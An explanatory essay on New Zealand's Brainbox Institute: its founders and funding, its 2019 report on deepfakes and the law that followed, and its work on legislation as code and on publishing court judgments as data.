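# Brainbox Institute: a New Zealand think tank on synthetic media, law as code and platform regulation

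## How Brainbox was founded, funded and run

Brainbox Institute is a small think tank and consultancy in New Zealand that works on technology, law and public policy. Tom Barraclough and Curtis Barnes, both law graduates of the University of Otago, founded it in 2018. Its first major report, in 2019, was about deepfakes, which are images, sound or video (usually made with machine learning) that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Since then its people have written about turning statutes into computer code, publishing court judgments as data, AI policy, and what social media platforms should have to disclose about their conduct.

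### The people

Barraclough has degrees in politics and law and is a director of Brainbox, according to *Tom Barraclough*, a contributor page on the American law and security site Lawfare. Barraclough's interest in legal data predates Brainbox and goes back to disputes over injury compensation. New Zealand's state insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, covers injuries regardless of fault, and people who disagree with its decisions can end up in court. *Justice system must bring legal data into 21st century* (2020), a New Zealand Law Foundation notice about the report on judgments, credits the same authors with a 2015 study that searched those court decisions for evidence of what keeps injured people from getting justice. The foundation credits that study with significant policy reform. The 2020 project returned to the same material, this time using software on about 7,000 judgments.

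Barnes has a master's degree in law and edits for *AI and Ethics*, a Springer journal. Barnes has also worked on disability. The *Curtis Barnes* page on APO, an online library of policy research, lists a report proposing a legal framework to remove barriers for disabled New Zealanders. Not all of the staff have been lawyers. Allyn Robins, a senior consultant, studied physics, philosophy and theatre, then worked as an intelligence analyst in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Lawfare's *Allyn Robins* page.

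It is unclear whether Barnes is still involved. Lawfare's *Curtis Barnes* lists Barnes as director but is undated. Two Brainbox presentations from 2026 are by Barraclough and the researcher Ellen Strickland rather than Barnes, but this is only weak evidence that Barnes has left.

### From company to foundation

One founder wanted to set up an organisation because, after working with medico-legal systems, they thought large institutions deal more easily with outsiders whose goals and place in policy work they understand. A name and a reputation would make those relationships easier to start. Brainbox also gave the founders an organisation through which to administer research grants.

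The founders set Brainbox up as a limited liability company. Barraclough and Barnes signed the deepfakes report, *Perception inception* (2019), as directors of Brainbox Limited. A company needs little administration and suits a consultancy, and in 2018 this structure did not stop the founders from getting public-interest research money. But companies can pay profits to their owners, and many philanthropic funders will give only to bodies that cannot. In 2024 one of the founders said Brainbox planned to move to a not-for-profit model, partly to gain access to philanthropic funding and partly to formalise its commitment to the public interest. The new foundation was due in 2025.

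It is unclear whether the foundation now exists. Staff were still using the name "Brainbox Institute" in 2026, but they had also used it in 2020, when Brainbox was a company, so the name isn't evidence either way. Whether the foundation exists matters mostly for disclosure. New Zealand law has no specific legal form for foundations, and most bodies called foundations are charitable trusts. A charitable trust that registers as a charity must file annual accounts that anyone can read, while a small private company in New Zealand ownership generally doesn't have to.

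Brainbox is active. In *Sovereign AI*, a presentation from March, Barraclough (2026) announced a "soft launch" of an expanded AI Policy Tracker, a searchable collection of policy documents. Strickland's *Internet resilience for community resilience* (2026) followed in May and covers how communities can cope when storms or other disasters cut their internet connections. Strickland's framework has five parts: robustness, redundancy, resourcefulness, rapidity and relationships. "Relationships" means that the people responsible for cables and power should know the people responsible for emergency response before something breaks. As part of the case for resilience, Strickland cites the Climate Change Commission's estimate that about 97% of public spending on climate hazards goes to recovery and only 3% to building resilience. The work is to continue into 2027.

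### The Law Foundation grants

Brainbox's early research money came from the New Zealand Law Foundation, which had been the country's major funder of independent legal research since 1992. The foundation had given more than NZ$30 million to hundreds of projects, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *NZ Law Foundation to go into recess*.

In August 2016 the New Zealand Law Foundation opened a NZ$2 million fund, the Information Law and Policy Project, to prepare New Zealand law for changes in data, AI and cyber-security. The foundation's *Information Law & Policy Project* lists seven themes, including control over personal data, algorithmic decision-making and the effect of technology on democracy. Applications closed in July 2019. Barraclough and Barnes won three grants, described in the foundation's *Projects Funded* and its later notices about each report.

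| Subject | Grant | Named researchers | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | NZ$80,250 | Barraclough, Barnes | May 2019 |
| Court judgments as data | NZ$79,126 | Barraclough, Barnes, Warren Forster; Andrew Easterbrook and William Parry of OpenLaw NZ | December 2020 |
| Legislation as code | NZ$101,521 | Barraclough, Barnes, Hamish Fraser | March 2021 |

The three grants total NZ$260,897, or 13% of the fund. Brainbox may not have kept all of it, since two of the projects had outside partners. Larger awards went to a University of Otago team studying AI and the law (NZ$432,217) and a project on technology in legal education (NZ$347,000), but no other researcher on the foundation's list led three projects. Lynda Hagen, the foundation's executive director, reported in *New technology aids access to justice* (2019) that the fund's last two grants both went to Barraclough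 and Barnes's teams.

The deepfakes grant dates from about the time Brainbox was founded. Barraclough and Barnes described a nine-month project that ended in May 2019, so it began in the second half of 2018. They also thanked a centre for law and emerging technologies at Otago and the AR/VR Garage, an initiative of Auckland's economic development agency, for their support, but did not give sums.

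The Law Foundation held its last funding round in June 2020 and then went into recess, leaving about NZ$12 million to grow for ten to fifteen years before it makes grants again. It honoured the awards it had already approved, so the two later reports went ahead, but Brainbox had to find other funding for new work.

### Consultancy and overseas money

Consultancy was part of Brainbox's model from the start, and international projects became more prominent after 2020. In 2022 Brainbox became the first project lead of the Action Coalition on Meaningful Transparency, an international group concerned with what platforms disclose, according to *Tom Barraclough*, a biography published by Tech Policy Press. The biography does not include a sum for the work.

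The Internet Society Foundation's *Internet Infrastructure Climate Resilience Coalition* records a grant of US$199,842, running from the end of October 2024 to the end of March 2026, for the internet resilience research. At the exchange rates of the period, that is more than the three Law Foundation grants together. But the record names Strickland as the grantee and does not mention Brainbox, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as Brainbox's income.

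### What the money means for independence

The Law Foundation promised that its fund would feed into public and private work but remain independent. Some companies and agencies with an interest in the results were consulted when it was set up. NBR's *$2m fund launched to support IT law policy* (2016), a report in a New Zealand business newspaper, listed among those consulted Google New Zealand, the telecommunications company Spark, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner and InternetNZ, which looks after the .nz domain. A sceptic could connect this with the deepfakes report, which advised against substantial new law, a conclusion that a large platform would probably welcome.

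I don't

 find that link convincing. Advising on a fund's themes is a long way from having a say over its findings, and the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Project Overview and Research Themes* credits the fund to the foundation's own trustees. The later work is better evidence. With a grant to study legislation as code, Barraclough, Barnes and Fraser concluded that Parliament should not enact legislation in code at all. They also criticised a government bill for a national internet filter while MPs were still considering it, as the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) reported. Neither conclusion looks like an attempt to please a patron.

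Colin Gavaghan, who wrote an admiring foreword to the deepfakes report, held a chair at Otago named after the Law Foundation and co-led the Otago team with the NZ$432,217 grant. Overlapping roles like these are hard to avoid in a country of about five million people, but they mean that the foreword is not an outside review.

Paid advice raises a different problem, because the client picks the question, may see the answer before anyone else does, and decides whether to commission more work. Government agencies and technology companies are likely clients for advice on technology law, and Brainbox also comments publicly on how the law should treat them. Any policy consultancy has this conflict of interest, and the usual remedy is to disclose clients and fees. The Law Foundation published the exact amount of each grant. Without a similar record for consultancy, it is much harder to check who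 has paid for Brainbox's time since 2021 than who paid for the reports of 2019 to 2021.

### How New Zealand makes law

Brainbox has no formal power over legislation, so its influence depends on persuading people who do. New Zealand's Parliament has had a single chamber, the House of Representatives, since it abolished its upper house at the end of 1950. The House has about 120 members. Courts cannot strike down an Act, so a majority in the House is enough to change almost any law.

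Much of the detailed scrutiny therefore falls to select committees, small groups of MPs from several parties. After a bill passes its first reading, the House normally sends it to one, which invites anyone to make a written submission and hears some people in person. The committee then recommends changes, usually within about six months. The bill returns to the House for a second reading, a clause-by-clause debate and a third reading, and becomes law when the Governor-General signs it. The committee stage is a think tank's main public chance to get a clause rewritten, though a government with the votes can use urgency to skip it.

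Ministers introduce most of the bills that become law. An MP who is not a minister can propose a member's bill, but the House sets aside little time for these, so a ballot decides which ones it will consider. When places open up, parliamentary staff draw numbered counters from an old biscuit tin. A bill can wait for years or never be drawn. An MP can bypass the ballot by showing support from at least 61 members outside the executive. A bill that wins the ballot is introduced, but it must still go through the same stages as other bills and win a majority.

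### The Bill of Rights test

The New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 also constrains proposals to restrict deepfakes or online content. Section 14 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of any kind in any form, which is broad enough to cover a synthetic video. Section 5 permits only reasonable limits that are prescribed by law and that the state can show to be "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society".

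In *R v Hansen* in 2007, the Supreme Court drew on Canadian law to set out the usual way of applying section 5. A court asks whether the limit serves a purpose important enough to justify restricting a right, and whether it is rationally connected to that purpose. The court then asks whether the limit restricts the right more than is reasonably necessary, and whether its benefit is in proportion to its harm. A hypothetical offence of publishing a fake sexual video of a real person without their consent would have a good chance of passing, because it has a serious purpose and leaves most expression alone. An offence covering any synthetic video of a politician might serve the serious purpose of keeping elections honest, but it would probably fail on necessity because it would also catch obvious satire.

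A law that fails the test is still valid. Under section 4, courts must apply an Act even if it breaches the Bill of Rights, although under section 6 they must prefer a consistent meaning where the words allow one. Senior courts can declare an Act inconsistent, which obliges the government to respond but leaves the Act in force. Before a bill passes, the Attorney-General must report to the House if it appears to breach the Bill of Rights, but MPs can pass it anyway. So the test has much of its practical effect while people are still debating a bill's wording. Barraclough and Barnes used it this way in 2019, when they warned that a broadly drafted criminal offence could infringe the Bill of Rights and asked for outside input before Parliament changed the wording.

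The Act applies to the three branches of government and to anyone performing a public function under law. It ordinarily does not cover a private platform that deletes a user's post, but it does cover a statute that orders the platform to delete it.

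## The 2019 deepfakes report and how its advice has fared

Barraclough and Barnes published *Perception Inception* in May 2019, when governments were rushing to regulate online content. Two months earlier a gunman had livestreamed an attack on two Christchurch mosques, and Australia, Singapore and Britain were working on new rules. Barraclough and Barnes advised New Zealand to move more slowly. They thought existing law already covered most harmful uses of synthetic media, their term for the family of technologies that includes deepfakes. They predicted that any gaps would need "nuanced amendment" rather than a deepfake statute, and they named a section of the Crimes Act that Parliament should amend.

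Pornographic deepfakes, which were already circulating overseas, are a good test of this advice. Someone copies a woman's photos from Instagram and uses software to put her face on a performer's body in a pornographic film. The video appears to show her undressed, although she never undressed in front of a camera.

### Why they rejected a line between "fake" and "real"

Barraclough and Barnes thought that banning videos like that one as fakes could not work, because all digital media is manipulated. A phone's sensors turn light into data, and its software then filters out noise, adjusts the picture and sometimes merges the input from several lenses. Their best example is the first image of a black hole, which astronomers had released a month earlier. It combined data from eight telescopes that detect radio waves, which people cannot see. The image is almost entirely constructed, but scientists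 rely on it.

So a law against manipulated media would cover nearly everything. A law against misleading media has a different problem, because whether a clip misleads depends on its context. The same clip of a prime minister can be satire on a comedy site and fraud in an email. The law also punishes lying only in particular settings, such as fraud, perjury and defamation, and a general ban on false video would go well beyond that. Barraclough and Barnes wanted policymakers to ask how far someone had manipulated a recording, and how much this had damaged its reliability as a record of real events.

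This is a strong argument against banning "fake video" as such, but a much weaker one against narrower laws. A court can still tell a brightened photo from one with a swapped face, even though every photo involves some processing. A drafter can also avoid the word "fake". A 2018 American bill that Barraclough and Barnes discuss covered recordings that would falsely appear "to a reasonable observer" to be authentic, which is close to a test they use themselves.

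### The framework

Barraclough and Barnes sorted technologies by what they do, because a list of specific technologies would soon be out of date. *Capture* technologies, such as cameras and microphones, turn light or sound into data. *Manipulation* technologies, such as Photoshop, change the data or generate it from nothing. *Display* technologies, which include the files themselves, turn the data back into something people can see or hear. A phone does all three. An oil painting falls outside the framework because it isn't digital.

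The person who makes the face-swap video only manipulates the Instagram photos and film that other people shot. This matters legally because a law against secret filming is about capturing images, and the maker hasn't filmed anyone.

Three "conditions" then describe how people deal with the result:

- **Veridicality** is how far something appears to be a reliable record of a real event. A good face-swap scores high, although it can hurt the woman even if everyone knows that it is synthetic.
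- **Multiplicity** is the possibility that many people had a hand in it. Here they might include the friend who took the photos, the film's producers, the programmer who wrote the software, the maker and everyone who shared the video. Some of them did nothing wrong.
- **Dissemination** is whether anyone has passed it on. A video on the maker's laptop does different harm, and usually less, than one that the woman's colleagues have seen.

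Finally, Barraclough and Barnes asked where the harm comes from. Harm from *creation* might arise from using the woman's photos without permission, which could breach her privacy or someone's copyright. Harm from *content* lies in what the video shows, and is covered by censorship law, which bans some material outright. Harm from *dissemination* includes damage to her reputation and the distress of knowing that others are watching the video.

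The framework is good for finding the relevant law but less useful for deciding what the law should be. For example, it separates making a sexual deepfake privately from sharing one, but does not settle whether making one should be a crime. It also counts noise-cancelling headphones and reversing cameras as synthetic media technologies, which makes the term "synthetic media" too broad to define an offence. This breadth was deliberate, and was meant to discourage laws aimed at all synthetic media.

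### Existing law and its practical limits

The claim that attracted attention, that "at least 16 current acts and formal guidelines" already applied, comes from the press release, which Scoop published as *Resist rushing to new “deepfake” law, study finds*. The study lists 15 entries, but one combines the Fair Trading Act with the advertising industry's standards body, and counting those separately would make 16.

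Barraclough and Barnes made an ingenious argument that the Privacy Act can cover deepfakes, even though a false video discloses no private fact. The Act gives people a right to ask for the correction of wrong information about themselves, which would make little sense if wrong information were not "personal information". Blackmail law covers a threat to release a video whether or not the video is genuine. The Electoral Act makes it an offence to publish a statement known to be false in order to influence voters, from two days before polling day until the polls close, and its definition of "statement" includes images. Barraclough and Barnes wondered whether that offence should also cover people who are reckless about the truth, since someone who shares a convincing deepfake may not know that it is false.

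But Barraclough and Barnes set out to show only that these 16 laws could apply, and expressly avoided judging whether each was adequate, so the number doesn't show how well people are protected. Several of the laws wouldn't help the woman in the face-swap video, because she isn't standing for election and her face isn't being used to sell anything.

They put more weight on practical problems. The woman may not be able to find out who made the video. If that person is overseas, a New Zealand court may not be able to reach them. Few experts can prove how someone made a file, and a defamation case costs more than most people can afford. Courts are also slow, while a video can spread in hours. A new statute would face the same problems. "Enforcing the existing law will be difficult enough," Barraclough said in the press release.

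That is a good reason not to expect much from new law, but it doesn't show that the old law is sufficient. Sometimes the police know who made a video but can't bring a charge because the existing offence doesn't cover it, and new wording can fix that.

Most of the recommendations follow from this diagnosis. Barraclough and Barnes advised government agencies to agree on who is responsible for what, tell the public, and work out how to get forensic help. They wanted the Privacy Commissioner to start a public discussion about whether people can reasonably expect others not to make synthetic media of them without consent. They recommended that anyone publishing highly realistic material consider labelling it. They opposed giving people a property right in their own face or voice and preferred to extend privacy law. They also asked Parliament to amend section 216G of the Crimes Act.

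The early reception was friendly. The Science Media Centre's *Deepfake and the law* collected comments from three academics. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist, agreed with the warning against "knee-jerk" regulation but worried about the 2020 American election. Donald Matheson, a media scholar, also opposed a new law for each new technology and thought journalism's financial trouble was the bigger problem. Minh Nguyen, a computer scientist, pointed out that realistic video was still hard for most people to make, while a cloned voice was easier and could be used in phone scams. None of the three was a lawyer, and none commented on section 216G.

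### Is a face-swap a "recording"?

Section 216G defines an "intimate visual recording", and the sections after it criminalise making, possessing or publishing one. The main part of the definition covers a visual recording made "in any medium using any device" without the subject's knowledge or consent. The subject must be in a place where they could reasonably expect privacy, and must be naked or in underwear, having sex, or doing something like showering.

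On a narrow reading, the offence covers only hidden-camera recordings. A deepfake would fall outside it, because nobody recorded the woman in a private place and the naked body belongs to a performer who knew about the filming. Barraclough and Barnes found no sign that Parliament had deepfakes in mind when it created the offence.

The broad reading starts from the words "any device", which could include a computer running face-swap software. A recording "of" someone could be any recording that depicts them. Barraclough and Barnes used the section's wording to account for the two bodies. It refers first to "the person who is the subject of the recording" and then to "a person" who is naked. These could be different people, with the woman as the subject and the performer as the naked person. They also noted that the offence is listed among crimes against personal privacy, and that New Zealand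 courts have linked privacy to identity as well as to physical seclusion.

They concluded that a prosecutor would be justified in using the section against someone who made a sexual deepfake, but they wanted Parliament or the courts to settle whether the section was about capture or manipulation. They were right not to rely on their own reading, because a judge would be reluctant to send someone to prison over the difference between "the" and "a". The prosecution would also still have to deal with the private-place requirement.

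### The Harmful Digital Communications Act and the 2022 amendment

The woman's other main option was the Harmful Digital Communications Act, New Zealand's 2015 statute on online abuse. It covers information about a victim "whether truthful or untruthful", so she wouldn't have to prove that the video was synthetic. If it caused her serious emotional distress, a court could order its removal, a correction or an apology. Barraclough and Barnes argued that the Act could even apply to someone who merely told her that such a video existed. But it doesn't cover a person who makes the video and keeps it to themselves. Barraclough and Barnes also doubted that an apology would reach as many people as the video had.

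The 2019 report covered intent in much less detail, and intent turned out to be important. Under section 22, posting something harmful is a crime only if the poster meant to cause harm. Someone who puts a face-swap on a forum for money, or to amuse strangers, can say they never expected the woman to see it.

Parliament dealt with this problem in 2022, but only for some victims. A member's bill from the Labour MP Louisa Wall added section 22A, which makes it an offence to post an intimate visual recording without the subject's consent, whether or not the person posting it intended harm. This made it much simpler to prosecute someone for posting a real video of a former partner. But Parliament did not extend the definition of an intimate visual recording to synthetic images, so a prosecutor acting for the woman in the face-swap still had to prove intent to harm or persuade a court that the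 video was a "recording". Barraclough and Barnes had pointed out the problem with the word "recording" three years earlier.

### The deepfake bill

Laura McClure, an ACT party MP, took up the issue in 2025 and showed Parliament a fake nude she had made of herself. Her member's bill followed in October, according to *Scrolling into trouble*, a briefing by the law firm Simpson Grierson.

The New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* is very short. It would extend the definition of an intimate visual recording, in both the Crimes Act and the Harmful Digital Communications Act, to include recordings "created, synthesised, or altered" without the subject's knowledge or consent that appear to show the subject naked, in underwear or in a sexual act. The "subject" would include anyone who appears to be depicted.

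This would settle the face-swap case. The woman would count as the subject because she appears to be, no matter whose body was filmed or where. Making the video would be an offence even if nobody else saw it. Posting it would fall under section 22A, with no need to prove intent to harm.

MPs passed the bill unanimously at its first reading in May 2026, and a select committee took submissions until June. McClure told the committee in July that these cases were hard to prosecute because intent had to be proved (Otago Daily Times, *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation*, 2026). McClure knew of some cases that the police had not taken further, but acknowledged one successful prosecution earlier in the year.

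The bill's wording on consent needs more work. For real images, the Harmful Digital Communications Act applies whether or not the subject agreed to be recorded, because people often consent to a picture but not to its publication. The bill covers a synthetic image only if someone made it without the subject's knowledge or consent. If a couple made a deepfake of themselves and one of them later posted it out of spite, section 22A might not apply.

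Under section 22A, a person younger than 16 cannot consent to the posting of an intimate recording. In Mana Mokopuna's *Submission to the Social Services and Community Select Committee* (2026), the Children's Commissioner supported the bill but wanted to raise the age to 18 to match other laws on intimate images of children.

The bill may also be too broad, for a reason Barraclough and Barnes would recognise. Every photograph is "created", and the new definition drops the requirement of a private place. Read literally, it could cover a news photo of a topless protester in a public street, if the photographer didn't ask first, or a crude satirical video of a minister in underpants. A court would probably read the words more narrowly, given the bill's purpose and the Bill of Rights Act, but the committee could fix this by limiting the clause to images of things that didn't happen.

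The committee may have run out of time. The bill's progress page, New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), gave 19 November as the due date for the committee's report, but Parliament dissolved on 1 October for the election on 7 November. More than 60 unfinished bills were due to lapse, according to News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026), and McClure's was almost certainly among them. A new House can revive a lapsed bill by resolution, and the unanimous vote in May suggests that this one has a good chance. But in late November New Zealand was still waiting for special vote results and had no new government, according to *Australia's Digital Crackdown Is a Warning for New Zealand* (2026), a press release from the campaign group PILLAR NZ.

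### The five-year forecast

Barraclough and Barnes thought it likely that within five years, by May 2024, most internet users would regularly see realistic synthetic media "with no relationship to reality". Public image generators arrived in 2022 and cheap voice cloning soon afterwards, so the forecast was about right for pictures and sound. Video took a little longer. OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024 but didn't release it to the public until that December. It is hard to say exactly when most users began seeing this material regularly, but the forecast had clearly come true by 2026.

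The 2019 report also predicted that ordinary people would soon be able to make convincing fakes. At the time, making one took skill and, for video, around five to ten minutes of footage. "Nudify" apps now let people with no skill make a fake nude from a single photo.

### Nuanced amendment, or the cost of waiting?

The form of the bill matches the 2019 prediction almost exactly. It adds a few lines to two existing definitions, without creating a regulator or a separate deepfake offence. One of those definitions is in the section that Barraclough and Barnes had singled out, and the change resolves the question they had asked about it. A broad deepfake law written in 2019 would probably have had worse wording, because few people knew then what the technology would be used for.

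The case against them is that all this has taken more than seven years and still isn't law. Other countries moved sooner. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes a 2025 Act that made it an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of someone without their consent. In South Korea, making a sexual deepfake carries a maximum sentence of seven years, and watching one can also lead to prison. McClure's evidence also undercuts the claim that the main limits were practical rather than gaps in the law. The need to prove intent was such a gap, and it affected the victims Barraclough and Barnes were most concerned about.

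Parliament deserves most of the blame for the delay. MPs missed an obvious opportunity in 2022, and Barraclough and Barnes had not told them to leave section 216G alone. But their advice was mixed. They recommended an amendment but also said that existing law should have a chance to work "for now". Their press release urged the government not to rush and did not mention section 216G. A busy minister could easily have concluded that no change was needed.

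Barraclough and Barnes were probably also too relaxed about the companies that make the tools. They compared synthetic media software to knives and scalpels, which nobody bans just because people sometimes misuse them. That comparison works for Photoshop, but not for an app whose main purpose is to undress people without their consent. In March 2026 a select committee recommended an immediate ban on these apps, Simpson Grierson reported. McClure's bill would not ban them, and it would leave the woman in the face-swap video with most of the practical problems that Barraclough and Barnes described in 2019, starting with finding out who made the video.

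## Law written as computer code, and policy on AI

In their next major project, Barraclough and Barnes asked whether Parliament should write some of its laws as computer code. They worked with Hamish Fraser, a software developer, and published their report in March 2021. Legislation as code, also known as rules as code, means putting a statute's rules into a form that a computer can run.

### How a statute becomes a program

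The Citizenship Act 1977, for example, requires applicants for citizenship to have been in New Zealand for at least 1,350 days of the previous five years, and for at least 240 days in each of those years. Only days on which they had the right to stay indefinitely count. The Service Innovation Lab, a government team that tested new ways of delivering public services, turned this day count into code.

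A programmer starts by splitting the rule into conditions that are either true or false, then writes them in a form like this:

```
enough_days = (total days over five years >= 1350)
              and (days in every single year >= 240)
```

The computer then runs the program on a person's facts. Suppose an applicant was in New Zealand for 300, 290, 310, 230 and 330 days in five successive years. The total of 1,460 days is enough, but the fourth year is ten days short of the yearly minimum, so the answer is no.

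Even this simple rule requires interpretation. The statute's wording doesn't settle whether someone who flies out at 6 a.m. was "present in New Zealand" that day, so the programmer has to choose.

Other parts of the test need human judgement, such as the requirement that an applicant be "of good character". A program can check for a recent prison sentence, which normally rules an applicant out, but the minister can waive that rule in exceptional circumstances, which nobody can list in advance. Words like "reasonable" cause the same problem. A sensible program would count the days and leave the question of character to a person.

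One New Zealand team found that even a formula as short as (a / c) + (b / d) became "deceptively complex" once it had to cover self-employed people, injury compensation and changes of job, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Coding legislation for social good*.

### The "Better Rules" experiment

New Zealand's government had helped make the idea fashionable. In early 2018 the lab brought together tax officials, policy advisers, legislative drafters and a borrowed software developer for three weeks. They wanted to fix the problems caused by translating law repeatedly on its way into software. Policy staff and drafters write a law, analysts turn it into business rules, and programmers turn those into code. Each group works largely on its own, so mistakes can occur at every step.

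The Service Innovation Lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* proposed that all these people work together while the policy was still being developed. They would agree on a map of the concepts, write the rules as plain statements, and then develop the legal text and the code together. They would also write test cases using made-up people for whom the correct answers were known. The team tried the approach on two existing Acts and concluded that it was promising but didn't suit all legislation. The team developed the method in three weeks, which was too short a time to show that it saves money.

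The Canadian lawyer Jason Morris (2020), in *Blawx Rules as Code Demonstration*, traced the recent interest in rules as code to this lab. In one of its early products, the lab coded benefit rules for SmartStart, a website for new parents. It later acknowledged that this had essentially created another separate version of the rules.

A discussion on the government's online forum, recorded in the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Archived Loomio Forum Discussions*, shows how coding can add something that isn't in the law. A participant wrote that French programmers had found endless loops in legislation. Someone replied sceptically, asking whether the fault lay in the law or in the code. Another participant explained one case, in which a French benefit depended partly on how much of the same benefit the person already received, so the calculation kept calling itself. The rule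 made some sense because people who moved between regions could have been paid different amounts by different agencies. The programmers made the software stop after looking back three months, a cut-off they had chosen themselves.

### What the 2021 report recommended

Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes opposed enacting code as law, arguing that it would weaken the courts and give the executive too much power. For example, if Parliament enacted the citizenship rule as a program, someone would be "present" whenever the program counted them as present. A judge could no longer ask what Parliament meant by the word, or choose a reading that fits the Bill of Rights. Most MPs can't read code, so the officials and contractors who wrote it would make choices that Parliament never noticed.

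They saw coding as interpretation, so a coded statute is one reading of the law and a court can reject it. Tax guidance already works like this. Inland Revenue publishes its view of what a tax law means, and a taxpayer can argue in court that the view is wrong.

The authors also wanted officials to develop computer code alongside two statutes and let the public inspect it. The written statutes would remain the law. The New Zealand Law Foundation's announcement described the two laws as "drafted in computer code", which makes the proposals sound more contradictory than they are.

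One of the two laws was the Resource Management Act 1991, under which councils decide whether people may build on or otherwise use land. Many planning rules are easy to code. Wong's *Rules as Code* gives the example of a limit of two and a half storeys, and contrasts it with the old legal principle that people who ask a court for fairness must have "clean hands". The Act contains both sorts of rule. A computer can check a building's height, but a planner has to judge whether its effects on the environment are "more than minor". The authors wanted computers to process as much of each application as possible, and thought the Act should be redrafted with that in mind.

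The other was a bill to create a compulsory national internet filter for "objectionable" material, the legal category that includes child sexual abuse images. Here the criticism was mainly of the government. The bill let officials decide how the filter would work, and nobody had yet written the process for challenging a decision to block a site. A filter applies the law automatically whenever it blocks a page, so its design matters as much as the bill's wording. Working out the system in public would have let MPs see what they were being asked to approve.

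Parliament passed the bill later in 2021 without the filter, which the select committee had recommended removing. Many others had opposed the filter, and it is unclear whether Brainbox made a submission, so the report shouldn't get much of the credit. Political changes disrupted the planning proposal. Parliament replaced the Resource Management Act in August 2023, but a new government repealed the replacement that December and restored the old Act, which would have made any code written for the 2023 law useless within four months.

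The report's most practical recommendation has had less attention. Some New Zealand statutes already let agencies use "automated electronic systems" to make decisions if the systems are reasonably reliable. A program can run for years without crashing and still give people the wrong answer, so the report asked Parliament to specify how to judge reliability, including whether the system interprets the law correctly.

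### The advocates' reply

Morris, who developed a free tool for coding legal rules, had answered some of these worries before the final report came out. Barraclough had posted a test case online and asked for comments. The team was testing whether one person with legal training could model an existing statute alone, and was concerned that the result would be only that person's interpretation.

In *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code*, Morris called this concern "very silly". Nobody, whether judge, clerk or programmer, can apply a law without interpreting it. The team had also spent a lot of time on whether "a claimant" and "the claimant" in one sentence were the same person, much as Barraclough and Barnes had with "a person" in the Crimes Act. Morris advised picking the best reading and coding it, as an official would have to do anyway.

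Morris thought coded rules needed only to be no worse than current practice, in which officials often guess or don't notice that a law is unclear. Code also makes an interpretation easier to test. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can easily check but a lawyer can't work through by hand. Advocates want to start with easy questions rather than predict the outcome of close court cases.

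Morris is right that interpretation is unavoidable, and Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes reached much the same conclusion. But "no worse than a clerk" is too low a standard for software, because a clerk's mistake affects far fewer people. In the late 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, then demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of people. The averaging had no legal basis. Running all 1,024 tests wouldn't have caught that error if the people who wrote the tests also believed averaging was lawful.

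The legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford (2025) made a stronger argument for code in *Rules as code, the rule of law*. She argued that modern legislation is already so long and detailed that few people can read a statute and reason about it, so critics who imagine citizens doing this are defending a kind of law that has mostly gone. A parent trying to work out a childcare subsidy isn't going to read the Social Security Act, so a good calculator makes the law more accessible to them.

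The report's constitutional argument also has few direct opponents. According to the Jersey Legislative Drafting Office, which runs its own rules as code project, most people working in the field think the human-language text should remain the law, and only a minority want the code to be official. The main disagreement is about how much to code, and when. In *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion* (Soni and Adithya, 2025), Matthew Waddington, who leads the Jersey project, recommended going step by step when asked about discretion.

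A similar view now prevails in international policy. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) proposes that the legal text stay binding, with code linked to the provisions it comes from. Barraclough and Fraser were among 15 people thanked in an earlier OECD primer for important contributions, although most of the field already held this view.

The 2026 proposal also assumes that coding a law does not affect how people interpret it. That is true in court, but much less so at a benefits office. If a ministry's software calculates everyone's payment and hardly anyone appeals, the interpretation coded into the software determines what most people are paid.

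### Now that AI can write the code

When Morris replied to Barraclough, automatically turning a statute into code was a distant prospect and seemed to require a huge collection of existing translations. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can now draft such code in minutes. This removes much of the cost, one of the main practical objections to coding old laws.

Using a language model to code the law doesn't remove the need to decide what the law means. A model's program for the citizenship rule will also contain an answer to the 6 a.m. question, and the output may not flag it. A useful check would be to have several models code the same section separately and compare the results. If their programs give different answers for the same person, the section is probably ambiguous and a lawyer should look at it.

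For simple rules, it would usually be a mistake to skip the code and ask an AI model to apply the statute directly. A program gives the same answer to two people with the same facts, and an outsider can inspect each step.

Barraclough later co-wrote *Governing Digital Legal Systems* (2024), which argues that rules-as-code systems need the kinds of checks that people now propose for AI, such as transparency and risk management. This is sensible, since a person who loses a benefit by mistake has the same complaint whether a language model or a conventional program made the error.

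The 2021 report also recommended an "incubator or sandbox" where government, companies, academics and civil society could build and test coded laws together. Barraclough and Fraser later wrote a prospectus for one, Digital Legal Systems Lab (2023). They asked for money, staff and a formal structure, and proposed that each group help stop the others from taking over. It is unclear whether anyone funded it in that form. The two have since worked as Syncopate Lab, whose projects include a system that lets organisations send data to regulators automatically, according to the lab's *Digital regulatory infrastructure and rules as code in New Zealand*.

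### Court judgments as data

A companion report in December 2020 covered access to court decisions. Judgments are part of the law, but people with commercial subscriptions can see more of them than the public can. Barraclough pointed out that nobody would accept such unequal access to statutes.

New Zealand judgments have no copyright, but the official law reports do. A council with a legal monopoly dating from 1938 oversees those reports, and a commercial publisher produces them. Barnes said this often meant that the government was paying a company "for access to its own work product". The researchers found the Ministry of Justice's free websites patchy, and some tribunals simply sent people to NZLII, a free legal database that received no government money.

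The researchers wanted courts to publish judgments with invisible labels that software can read, marking details such as the parties, the date and the statute involved. Judges could keep writing as before. The labels could also mark names a court had suppressed, so that newspapers and social media companies would know not to publish them. The New Zealand Law Foundation reported that the researchers proposed starting with a pilot in a lower-level tribunal.

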